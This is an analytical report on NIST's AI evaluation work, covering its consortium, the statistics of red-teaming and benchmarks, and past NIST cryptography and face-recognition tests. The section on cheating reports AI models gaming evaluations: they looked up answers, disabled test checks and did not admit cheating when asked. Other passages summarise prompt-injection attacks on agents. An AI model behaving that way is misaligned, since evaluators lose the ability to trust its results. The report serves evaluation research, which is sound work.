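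The plan calls for small changes. The 2023 framework never uses the words "misinformation" or "climate change", although MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of AI. The framework does have a category on workforce diversity, GOVERN 3, and several passages that recommend diverse teams. The Generative AI Profile mentions misinformation, but the order does not name that document. Nothing in the order concerns security testing, risk tolerance or outside review.

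NIST could still use the occasion to make larger changes. It had already planned a formal review, with input from the AI community, by 2028. Under its numbering system, a minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one version 2.0.

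## What did the AI Safety Institute Consortium do?

NIST wrote the AI RMF mostly by asking the public for comments. It also wanted a standing group of experts for its work on frontier models, so in February 2024 it convened the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). Most of the leading American AI developers joined. The consortium had five working groups and met in person for the first time that December, but then largely dropped out of public view. NIST relaunched it in May 2026 with a new name and broader aims.

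### How organisations joined

NIST invited members on 2 November 2023 through the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), asked organisations for a letter describing the role they wanted, their expertise, and the products or data they would use. NIST said it would select participants on a first-come, first-served basis from those who had sent complete letters.

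NIST had received more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The membership list NIST (2024) released at the launch has 224 names. Membership passed 280 by June and 290 by December, so more than half the letters had probably not led to membership by then.

Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a US federal laboratory works with an outside party. VentureBeat reported that members also had to pay $1,000 a year. That fee was negligible for Microsoft and affordable for most charities, and members' staff time almost certainly cost more.

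NIST expected members to bring expertise in at least one of 17 areas, ranging from red-teaming to economic analysis. It also wanted models, data, computing or other infrastructure, and space for meetings. But a developer did not have to bring a model, because the notice opened the consortium to anyone who could contribute "expertise, products, data, and/or models".

### Who belonged

The table sorts the members at launch and those on the list NIST updated in October 2026. The counts are approximate because some members fit more than one row. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, is a nonprofit that also builds models.

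| Type of member | February 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI model developers | 18 | 13 |
| Other companies | 101 | 84 |
| Trade bodies | 13 | 13 |
| Universities | 38 | 44 |
| Nonprofits | 51 | 34 |
| Governments and public agencies | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 224 | 190 |

The launch list included many companies whose main business is not developing AI models, such as the tractor maker Deere, Pfizer, several banks and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids. The nonprofits ranged from METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, to the National Fair Housing Alliance.

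NIST has not explained why the list is so much shorter now. The most likely reason is that existing members had to sign an amended agreement in 2026, and some may have let their membership lapse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are all still members, and Elon Musk's xAI has joined. Those no longer listed include Hugging Face, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Hispanic civil rights group UnidosUS and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. A few nonprofits have joined, such as the Future of Life Institute and Black in AI, but there are a third fewer nonprofits than at the launch.

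### Five working groups and few documents

The working groups were meant to help NIST carry out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. NIST does not seem to have published a list of what each group had to produce, but the November 2023 notice lists tasks for the whole consortium, and most of the groups match one of these tasks fairly well.

| Working group | Closest task in the notice |
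|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Guidelines and best practices for developing and deploying AI safely |
| Synthetic content | Guidance and tools for authenticating digital content |
| Capability evaluations | Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI abilities, especially harmful ones |
| Red-teaming | Guidance, methods and skills for successful red-teaming |
| Safety and security | Secure development practices for generative AI, including powerful models with harmful uses |

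The best public evidence of what the groups did comes from the December 2024 meeting at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* outlines three pieces of work that members presented there, without giving the findings in detail. One produced findings on a template that organisations could use to report voluntarily how they manage the risks in the Generative AI Profile. Another covered how to evaluate whether a model helps people misuse chemistry and biology. The third assessed the difficulties of protecting models against deliberate misuse.

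It is hard to credit the consortium with any particular NIST guideline. One of its groups worked on the same subject as the Generative AI Profile, but NIST attributes the outside advice on that document to the public working group, which was separate from the consortium.

The consortium may also have contributed to NIST AI 800-1, the unfinished guideline on misuse. Its safety and security group may well have discussed the document. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, was a member of that group. Yet he and his colleagues also commented on the first draft through NIST's public comment process. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, was also a member, and it used the same process to comment on the second draft (CDT, 2025).

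The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body, plainly thought that NIST was not using the consortium enough. Abbate and Lekas of SIIA urged NIST to have the consortium "develop, red-team, and fine tune the draft" before finalising it. SIIA was a member, so it would presumably have known if the consortium had already done this thoroughly.

NIST promised in the 2023 notice that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". More than two years later, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that the agency had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. An outsider cannot tell whether the groups contributed a good deal to NIST's drafts without credit or did very little.

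### The relaunch of 2026

By the end of 2024, NIST had closed the consortium to new members and expected to take applications again in 2025. That year the center changed its name and aims, and under the AI Action Plan, NIST was to convene the consortium to develop measurement science that would promote AI development. In March 2026, NIST still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its future work.

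NIST relaunched AISIC as the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. The group would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the adoption of American AI. In its formal notice, NIST (2026) called the consortium's research "ongoing". Two months later, however, NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests they had slowed a lot or stopped. It is unclear whether they did resume.

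NIST planned six task groups:

- One works on the zero draft for testing AI systems.
- One writes templates for documenting datasets, models and tests.
- One looks for gaps in the science of AI evaluation.
- One develops tools for annotating AI risks, for a NIST program on the effects of AI in use.
- One works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on weaknesses of language models such as flawed reasoning and leaks of sensitive information.
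- One restarts the earlier work on chemical and biological security.

The last of these is the closest to the center's tests for dangerous abilities. None is devoted to cyberattacks or red-teaming, although the IARPA group will study how vulnerable language models are to attack.

NIST also changed the expertise it asks members to bring. Its October 2026 page for applicants lists 11 areas, down from the original 17. NIST dropped seven, including AI safety, fairness and red-teaming, and added security vulnerabilities. The page also omits the earlier promise of open and transparent work, and NIST now says it will give members the full list of activities, goals and outcomes.

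The members' amended agreement limits their public statements about the consortium to a fixed text of a few sentences, and NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against anyone who goes further. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but they are supposed to send NIST the draft of any opinion article for clearance.

Some of this is reasonable, since a company could use its membership to suggest that NIST had approved its product, and the fixed text states that NIST endorses no product. But a ban on claiming endorsement would have been enough to prevent that. As NIST describes it, the rule would also seem to stop a nonprofit from saying that a task group had ignored its objections.

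### What NIST can learn by convening people

In slides for a workshop on AISIC, NIST described its consortia as partnerships on "pre-competitive" challenges, meaning problems that rival companies all want solved before they compete on products. One example was Genome in a Bottle, a NIST consortium that produces carefully studied samples of human DNA. Every maker of sequencing machines benefits from checking its results against the same samples, and none gives away much by helping.

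Parts of AI testing require several kinds of expertise. Suppose NIST wants to test whether a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. A biosecurity specialist knows which steps usually defeat amateurs. An engineer at an AI developer knows how much better a model does when it can search the web or try again, and a university statistician can work out how many attempts the test needs. None of them could design a good test alone, and NIST's own staff may not know enough to do it without them. Together they might produce a better method, a list of open problems or a set of objections to a draft.

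Companies have less reason to share what they know about their own weaknesses. An engineer who has found a way around her company's safeguards is unlikely to describe it, or to reveal what the company's next model can do, in front of competitors and a few hundred other organisations. Yet testers of frontier models need this information most.

Consortium membership did not give NIST a way to test developers' models itself. NIST's March 2026 slides list access to models, before and after release, under separate memoranda with individual developers, and list the consortium agreement among arrangements that provide private benchmarks and proprietary data. The fixed text for members also states that "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". OpenAI could therefore send staff to the red-teaming group without giving NIST a model to test. NIST also could not direct the members'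 own teams to test anyone's model, although in February 2024 it called the consortium "the largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date".

### Did companies steer it?

Industry influence could weaken the guidelines even if everyone acts in good faith. Large companies can afford to take part in more of the work than small charities can, as on international standards committees. The agency running the meetings wants a text that most members will accept and, ideally, use. If a draft advises developers to test for biological dangers before every release, a company might object that this would take too long. Adding "where feasible" would settle the argument, but after enough such changes the guideline might recommend little that companies weren't already doing.

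NIST has a further reason to avoid upsetting the largest developers because it needs access to their models. It would be awkward to press a company for a model while overruling its engineers on a draft.

The membership figures give this worry some support. Companies and trade bodies made up 59% of the members at the launch and 58% in October 2026. Larger organisations could also join more of the working groups. LF AI & Data, an open-source foundation that technology companies support, reported that people from its generative AI community had joined all five. In its comments, GovAI mentioned one researcher in one task force, although it may have sent others.

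Trade bodies did ask for softer guidance. In its comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, SIIA asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where NIST could not yet give technical guidance on carrying them out. The request is reasonable given how immature the science is, but the label would also give developers a good excuse to skip the difficult practices.

Still, there is no sign that companies weakened any particular document through the consortium. They had no veto over NIST's guidelines, and the second draft of AI 800-1 was much fuller than the first, which would be unlikely if trade bodies had been in charge. Several nonprofits in the consortium, such as METR and Redwood Research, also know a lot about frontier models and could challenge a developer's technical claims.

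The largest change in the consortium's direction came from the White House, whose AI Action Plan called for a consortium that promotes AI development. NIST reorganised the existing one to do so. Many companies probably welcomed the new aims, and some may have lobbied for them, but they could have lobbied without a working group.

This evidence is limited because influence inside a working group would leave no public trace. For example, a company's engineer could have talked NIST out of a recommendation before the first draft appeared.

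NIST's defenders can reply that a small agency has no other way to get this knowledge. ETCentric's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Debuts with 200 Members*, quoting VentureBeat, put NIST's staff at about 3,400 and its budget at just over $1.6 billion in early 2024. Only a small part of that money went to AI, and the rest paid for NIST's other work, such as atomic clocks. The people who knew most about frontier models worked for the companies that built them, usually for far more than a government salary. Guidelines written without them would probably have contained mistakes obvious to engineers at companies like OpenAI.

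That is a strong argument for consulting the developers but a weaker one for relying on a large consortium, because NIST can also hire specialists or make agreements with individual evaluators, as the center has done with METR and others. It also does not justify keeping the discussions private. SIIA, GovAI and the Center for Democracy & Technology all commented publicly on AI 800-1, so anyone can compare their comments with the next draft and see whose suggestions NIST adopted. NIST could allow the same check on the consortium by publishing the groups' minutes and the changes that members propose.

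## How does adversarial testing differ from ordinary measurement?

When a NIST laboratory calibrates a steel gauge block, the block's length is stable, apart from small changes with temperature that the staff can correct for. The staff follow an agreed procedure, and another competent laboratory that follows it should get nearly the same length. The certificate states how far off the result might be, perhaps a few hundred-thousandths of a millimetre. Metrology, the science of measurement, depends on these four conditions, and an attack on an AI model meets none of them very well.

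### A moving target

Developers update their models often, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that even the same version may have materially different capabilities depending on which company runs it, for instance because some companies compress it. Identical runs can also give different answers even when the tester has set the model's deliberate randomness to zero. Unlike a steel sample, a model may also behave differently if something in the prompt suggests that it is being evaluated.

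There is also less agreement on procedure in adversarial testing than in ordinary measurement. The organisers of a 2024 red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacking conference had no standard definition of a flaw to use. According to *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, they treated behaviour that significantly violated the model's own documentation as a flaw. They also required contestants to show that an attack was statistically likely to work, since a model may give a bad answer once by chance.

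The usual measure in this field is the attack success rate, which Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, define as successful attacks divided by total attempts. This rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. Experts might break a model in 40 of 100 attempts, for example, while beginners break the same model in 2 of 100. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that such rates are worth comparing only if testers have first defined what counts as a success and chosen prompts that fit that definition.

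Publishing an adversarial test can spoil it, because developers can then train a model to refuse the known attacks. That model will do much better when another laboratory repeats the test, though it may be hardly any safer. NIST's reference peanut butter, by contrast, is just as useful after its measured contents are published. Ahmad and colleagues, who included staff from the NIST center, therefore published only 95 attacks, which had worked against Qwen, a Chinese model, but against none of the closed models. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to the American and British government testers.

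Another remedy is to keep collecting new attacks. The contest behind that paper, run by the security company Gray Swan with the center as a partner, now recurs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. New rounds supply new attacks, but the contestants and their methods also change, so a lower attack success rate in August than in April does not necessarily mean that the models improved.

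### What repeated attempts can show

Suppose an attack works with chance *p* each time someone tries it, and the tries are independent. One try fails with chance 1 − *p*, and *k* tries all fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success (*p* = 0.05), the chance of at least one success is about 40% in ten attempts and about 92% in fifty. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model blocks 95% of attacks, even though a persistent amateur could get through in an afternoon.

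A tester who has seen no failures needs a different formula. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random trials is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper end of the 95% confidence range. After 300 random trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

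At a failure rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 5% chance, a tester would need about 58,000 trials without a failure. A computer can run that many short prompts, but a team of virology specialists could not carry out that many trials.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines this problem for rare failures and considers where more data would close the gap in the evidence and where it would not. The distinction matters because more random trials will not help much against an attacker who doesn't choose attacks at random.

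### An attacker who chooses

Both formulas assume that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, but a real attacker chooses the next attempt after seeing how the last one failed.

If ten of a million possible phrasings of a forbidden request get past a model's safeguards, a tester who tries 300 at random has a 99.7% chance of finding none of them, and would then report a failure rate below 1%. That report would be correct, since the true rate is 0.001%. But an attacker may notice that the safeguards are weaker when a request looks like a translation exercise, try twenty variations, and find one of the ten. The attacker can then use that phrasing every time and share it with others. The failure rate over random phrasings is almost useless for estimating this attacker's chance of success.

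Attackers can also start from an attack that worked elsewhere. In the Gray Swan contest, participants tried to hijack AI agents into 41 kinds of harmful behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 behaviours and several model families. An attacker who tries one of these strategies on a new model has a large advantage over a tester who starts with random prompts.

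The formula for repeated tries can also overestimate the chance of success. A 5% success rate might mean that one prompt in twenty always works and the others never do. In that case, someone who repeats a single prompt fifty times still has only a 5% chance of success.

How much we can learn from a red team that finds nothing depends mostly on how likely the team was to find a fault if there was one. Suppose a serious fault seems as likely as not before the test. If the team would have found it 60% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to about 29%. If the team would have found it only 10% of the time, the probability falls to about 47%, so the test was nearly worthless. Finding a fault is much easier to interpret. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes, red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", and one working attack is enough for that.

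A metrologist would want to measure a red team's detection rate. To do this, a laboratory could give the team a model with known weaknesses and count how many the team finds, much as NIST's customers check their equipment against a reference sample. This would expose a careless team, but it would be a weaker test of the team's ability to find new kinds of weakness, which are probably the most worrying.

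### What NIST's benchmark guidance adds

In a draft on AI measurement, NIST said it did not believe a single meaningful metric for all of AI was possible. It said it would concentrate on basic research and on the applications that most needed measurement.

Its draft guideline NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, in which a computer gives a model a fixed set of tasks and grades the answers. The practices follow the order of the work:

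- Before the test, evaluators define what they want to know and choose benchmarks that measure it.
- During the test, they design a protocol, write the code, keep track of the runs and look for bugs.
- Afterwards, they analyse the results statistically, share the details and limit their claims to what the evidence supports.

Much of this is ordinary laboratory practice, but AI testing has often lacked it. The draft also borrows from Technical Note 1900, NIST's general guide to measurement uncertainty, and separates two sources of variation. A model may answer the same question differently on another day, and a different set of questions might have produced a different score.

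The draft also covers performance optimisation, which most evaluators call elicitation. A model may look weak because the tester wrote a poor prompt or allowed it too little time to reason, so evaluators should try to improve its performance before they record a score. In doing so, they risk adjusting the prompt until it happens to suit the particular test questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guide builds on NIST's draft, recommends using a few items for exploration, about 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. Nobody should look at that last group while tuning.

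NIST says automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and are most useful when time, expertise or money is short. It expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. The Network's guide leaves out red-teaming and studies of human uplift.

Even within benchmarking, averages can hide what matters most for security. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers pointed out that ordinary accuracy scores treat a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures. They asked NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. NIST's draft already noted that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", but treated this as an emerging practice.

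### Two models with the same score

NIST's companion report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3) is about what a benchmark score measures. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, how well a model does on the test questions, from generalized accuracy, how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. Two models take a 100-question test ten times, and both average 80%. The steady model gets the same 80 questions right every time, while the erratic model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly in every run.

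| Model | Average score | 95% range for these 100 questions | 95% range for similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 72% to 88% |
| Erratic | 80% | 77.5% to 82.5% | 77.5% to 82.5% |

The steady model would get the same results on another run of this test, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. But the tester has only 100 distinct results, each repeated ten times, and a new set of questions might contain more of the kind this model gets wrong. Its generalized accuracy is therefore uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. Every question is equally hard for the erratic model, so all 1,000 of its answers are informative, and the uncertainty is only about 2.5 points.

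If the questions are attacks, a right answer means resisting one. An attacker who finds one of the steady model's 20 weak spots can use it every time, but gains nothing by repeating the other 80 attacks. Against the erratic model, ten tries at any attack have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The steady model's developer can fix 20 specific faults, while the erratic model's developer has a more general problem. A report that gave only the average would hide these differences.

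NIST found a milder version of the same pattern in real data. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. The models' results on any single question were more consistent in the table set, but the questions in that set differed more from one another.

To separate these effects, NIST proposes generalized linear mixed models, a standard technique in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. In a common version, the analyst estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. The chance is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal and about 88% when ability is 2 units higher. NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and it often gave narrower uncertainty ranges than simpler calculations. The method needs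 more assumptions, but analysts can check some of them against the data.

Generalized accuracy makes sense if the test questions are a fair sample of some larger population. That assumption causes trouble in security work because nobody can draw a fair sample of the attacks that people will invent next year.

### When the model cheats

The center's staff have had to think like attackers about their benchmarks, because the models they test sometimes exploit loopholes. Hamin and Edelman, two of its researchers, define cheating as solving a task through a gap between what the evaluators meant to measure and what they built. Their *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the center used an AI tool to search its old test records for examples of cheating.

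They sorted their findings into two kinds. In "solution contamination", a model finds the answer, for instance by searching the internet for a walkthrough of a hacking puzzle. In "grader gaming", it passes the automatic grading without doing the task. Some models, for example, disabled the checks meant to test their code.

| Benchmark | What models did | Records with a success due to cheating (at least) |
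|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Looked up answers and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs | Found later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, an internal test of exploiting known flaws | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too small to change a comparison between models much, but they are lower bounds, and the highest is for a test of a dangerous ability. That case is also the hardest to classify. A model that crashes a server by flooding it with traffic has not shown that it can exploit the flaw being tested, so a metrologist should not count it as a success, even though the crash would still harm the server's owner.

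Cheating can also make a comparison unfair to models that stick to the intended task. The center defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, so it does not have to decide whether a model "knew" it was breaking a rule. It suggests reading the records, closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly and agreeing for each benchmark which tools a model may use.

Other testers have found larger effects. According to NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, Scale AI saw performance drop by about 15% when it blocked models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic wrote tasks that no model could complete honestly, and some leading models cheated on most of them. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests models, had seen cheating attempts in hacking tests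 from every model it checked for them. The models did not reliably admit it when asked. Closing known loopholes is therefore only a temporary fix, and testers have to keep looking for new ones.

### Measuring how much a model helps

A benchmark measures what a model can do by itself. For biological weapons, for example, it may be more useful to measure how much the model helps a person. NIST's draft SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is about evaluating this help, called uplift. Uplift need not be harmful. According to NIST, the center's March 2026 agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, is partly about measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity.

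An uplift study uses a basic design familiar from medical trials. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, compare how many in each group complete a task, and might give the group without the model only an internet search. Suppose that 30 of 100 novices succeed at a harmless laboratory task with the model's help and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +22, so the researchers could not rule out that the model made no difference. Cutting the margin of error to 5 points would take about 570 people in each group, all of whom would need to be trained, supervised and paid.

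Measuring uplift suits NIST very well. Somebody has to define the task, choose a fair comparison group, set the sample size in advance, and avoid reporting "no uplift" when the study was too small to detect it. An agreed method would make it easier to compare studies of different models.

A volunteer with a free afternoon is a poor substitute for a determined attacker with six months and some training. A study that relies on volunteers will underestimate the danger if they are bad at prompting or if the safeguards that stop them would not stop a skilled jailbreaker. Researchers can reduce the problem by training the participants or giving them a model without safeguards, but they then have to judge, as an attacker would, which kind of person to imitate.

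### Keeping the questions secret

NIST launched another program, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that it would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. NIST withholds the test data so that developers cannot train on it, deliberately or by accident. The program focuses first on large vision language models, which work with images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

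Held-back data is a good answer to contamination, because a model that has memorised a public benchmark gains nothing from it on questions it has never seen. Every developer also faces the same test. Holding data back makes it harder to tune a model to the test, a danger NIST has raised elsewhere. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that the agency's TEVV-Athlon draft cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

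Keeping the questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. The secrecy can also erode, because a developer that enters many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score learns a little about the hidden data each time, unless NIST limits entries or replaces the questions. Even a secret exam is fixed in advance, whereas a human attacker can spot a weakness in a model's answer and press on it.

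### Dividing the work

NIST's habits are most valuable when testers can say in advance what they want to count, as when they compare models on the same tasks, run uplift studies, check whether a score is more than luck, or write a report that another laboratory could follow. These habits also help after a red team finds an attack that works. If the team gets an agent to leak a password once, a careful experimenter can run the same attack 200 times, on several versions of the agent, to find out how often it works.

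Finding an attack requires different habits from measuring it. The tester has to abandon a plan that isn't working, follow a hunch, try a trick that worked on another model, and keep going after the scheduled tests are over. A strict protocol would make this harder. NIST seems to accept this. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST official Przybocki said that red-teaming and field testing can reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time".

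The center's hijacking experiments combine adversarial testing and ordinary measurement fairly well, because an automated attacker adapts while the staff measure how much effort it needs. Effort is probably more useful to report than a success rate alone. A reader learns more from "Two specialists with full access found no way through in three weeks" than from "0% of attacks succeeded", and another team can try to beat that result. NIST's draft glossary of attacks (2026) also covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, which would help testers describe the kind of attacker they imitated.

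Measurement cannot show that a model is safe from attack. A gauge block's certified length holds because nobody is trying to change it. For a frontier model, an honest tester can certify only who attacked it, what help they had, how long they spent, and what they found.

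## How has NIST tested other technologies that face attackers?

NIST was dealing with attackers long before anyone asked it to test AI models. It has run contests to choose encryption methods, measured face recognition software and investigated collapsed buildings. Only the building investigators can compel cooperation. The encryption contests are voluntary, but they have exposed serious faults because anyone may attack the entries and publish the results.

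### Ciphers that anyone could attack

In the 1990s the US government's standard cipher had keys only 56 bits long. That allowed about 72 quadrillion keys, and in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that found the right key in less than three days. According to a NIST project timeline, the agency had already called for candidates for a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), on 12 September 1997.

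Entry was voluntary, but NIST required designers to publish their complete design and let everyone use the winner without paying royalties. NIST accepted 15 designs in 1998. Most of the attacks on them came from outside the agency, often from rival teams, who had an obvious reason to search hard for weaknesses. One group of cryptographers worked out an attack on MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, during the conference where its designers presented it.

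Five finalists remained in 1999. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, helped NIST by simulating how the finalists would perform in hardware. NIST published the NSA's report in May 2000 so other researchers could check it. Nobody knew of an attack on any of the finalists when NIST made its choice, so it also weighed speed, efficiency and flexibility. On 2 October 2000 it picked Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it published the standard in November 2001.

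NIST used the same method for the harder problem of defending against quantum computers. A large one could break the public-key cryptography that protects most internet traffic, so in December 2016 NIST asked for replacements that would resist such an attack. It accepted 69 submissions and spent the next few years narrowing them down.

Two of the most promising entries failed in 2022. In February Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, published an attack on Rainbow, one of three finalists for digital signatures. The attack recovered a secret key for one version of Rainbow in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. On 5 July NIST chose its first four algorithms and kept SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, for further study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's users had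 to reveal some extra information about their secret calculation, and Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover the key from this information.

Both failures are evidence that the contest worked, because neither method was included in the standards NIST published in 2024. They also show that a clean record is limited evidence of security. Specialists had studied the idea behind SIKE for 11 years, and if NIST had chosen it on 5 July, the attack would have come less than four weeks later.

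The attackers were outside researchers, and most took no money from NIST. Breaking a finalist makes a cryptographer's reputation. Microsoft, whose researchers had helped design SIKE, had also offered $50,000 to anyone who could solve a small version of it. The attackers could publish their results without the designers' permission.

### A random-number generator with a possible back door

Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, shows what can happen when NIST does not choose an algorithm through an open contest. Computers use random numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Kelsey (2014), who worked for NIST, recalled in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* that NIST and the NSA wrote the relevant standards together and that the NSA provided this generator. NIST published the standard in 2006.

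The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is thought to be far too hard for ordinary computers. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

1. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the x-coordinate of the result, leaving out 16 bits.
2. It multiplies *P* by *s* and uses the x-coordinate of that result as the next secret number.

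Suppose the people who chose the points know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They see one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, which gives them *sQ*. They then multiply by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This is the result of the second step, so they now have the next secret number and can predict everything the generator will produce. The output looks nearly random to anyone who does not know *d*.

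Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described this possibility at a public conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing *d*, and no public document proves that the NSA knew it. But NIST could easily have fixed the problem by choosing new points through a procedure that anyone could check, so that nobody would know *d*. The standard let users generate their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the published ones, and NIST left this arrangement in place for six years.

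In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had put a back door in a NIST standard. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator in question, and reopened the standard for public comment (Kelsey, 2015). The revised standard, published in June 2015, left out Dual_EC_DRBG.

NIST's director also asked for an outside review. The agency's main advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, recruited a panel of experts, who each wrote a separate report, and published its own conclusions in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). According to NIST's summary, the experts found "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" that had let the generator into the standard despite known concerns about its security. Computerworld's *Overreliance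 on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* blamed a lack of expertise inside NIST and too much trust in the NSA. Looking back, Kelsey saw many reasons why NIST should have rejected or changed the generator.

NIST seems to have lacked enough specialists of its own to judge the NSA's advice and enough independence to refuse it. It could not stop asking for that advice, because Congress had directed it to consult agencies such as the NSA. More legal power would not have helped, because NIST already had full control over its own standard. Secrecy was not the main problem either, since the 2007 warning was public. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments after the review.

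### Face recognition tests on private data

NIST's face recognition evaluations are also voluntary, but here NIST does the testing. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) sets out what a developer agrees to:

- The developer hands over its algorithm as compiled software, which NIST can run but cannot easily read.
- NIST publishes all the results under the developer's name, and nobody may enter anonymously.
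- The developer can withdraw without a public record only until NIST receives the software.
- NIST uses the software only for the agreed test and gives it to no third party without permission.

These are strict terms for a voluntary programme. The withdrawal rule is especially useful because it prevents developers from withholding a score after seeing it.

Developers accept the terms because they want customers. A good NIST result is "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and sometimes an explicit requirement, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. A vendor that skips the tests may lose more business than one that gets a mediocre score.

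The programme's best-known findings date from December 2019. NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, and found that accuracy often differed between demographic groups. In one-to-one matching, where the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. An algorithm that confused two white strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, for example, might confuse two Asian strangers once in 1,000 or once in 100. Algorithms from Asian developers tended to show a smaller gap between Asian and white faces, and some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups.

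Vendors are unlikely to have welcomed these findings, but NIST published them with the vendors' names. This is good evidence that a voluntary programme can publish embarrassing results about its participants and survive. It could not do the same for companies that stayed away, such as Amazon, which was then selling its Rekognition service to police forces but had not submitted an algorithm.

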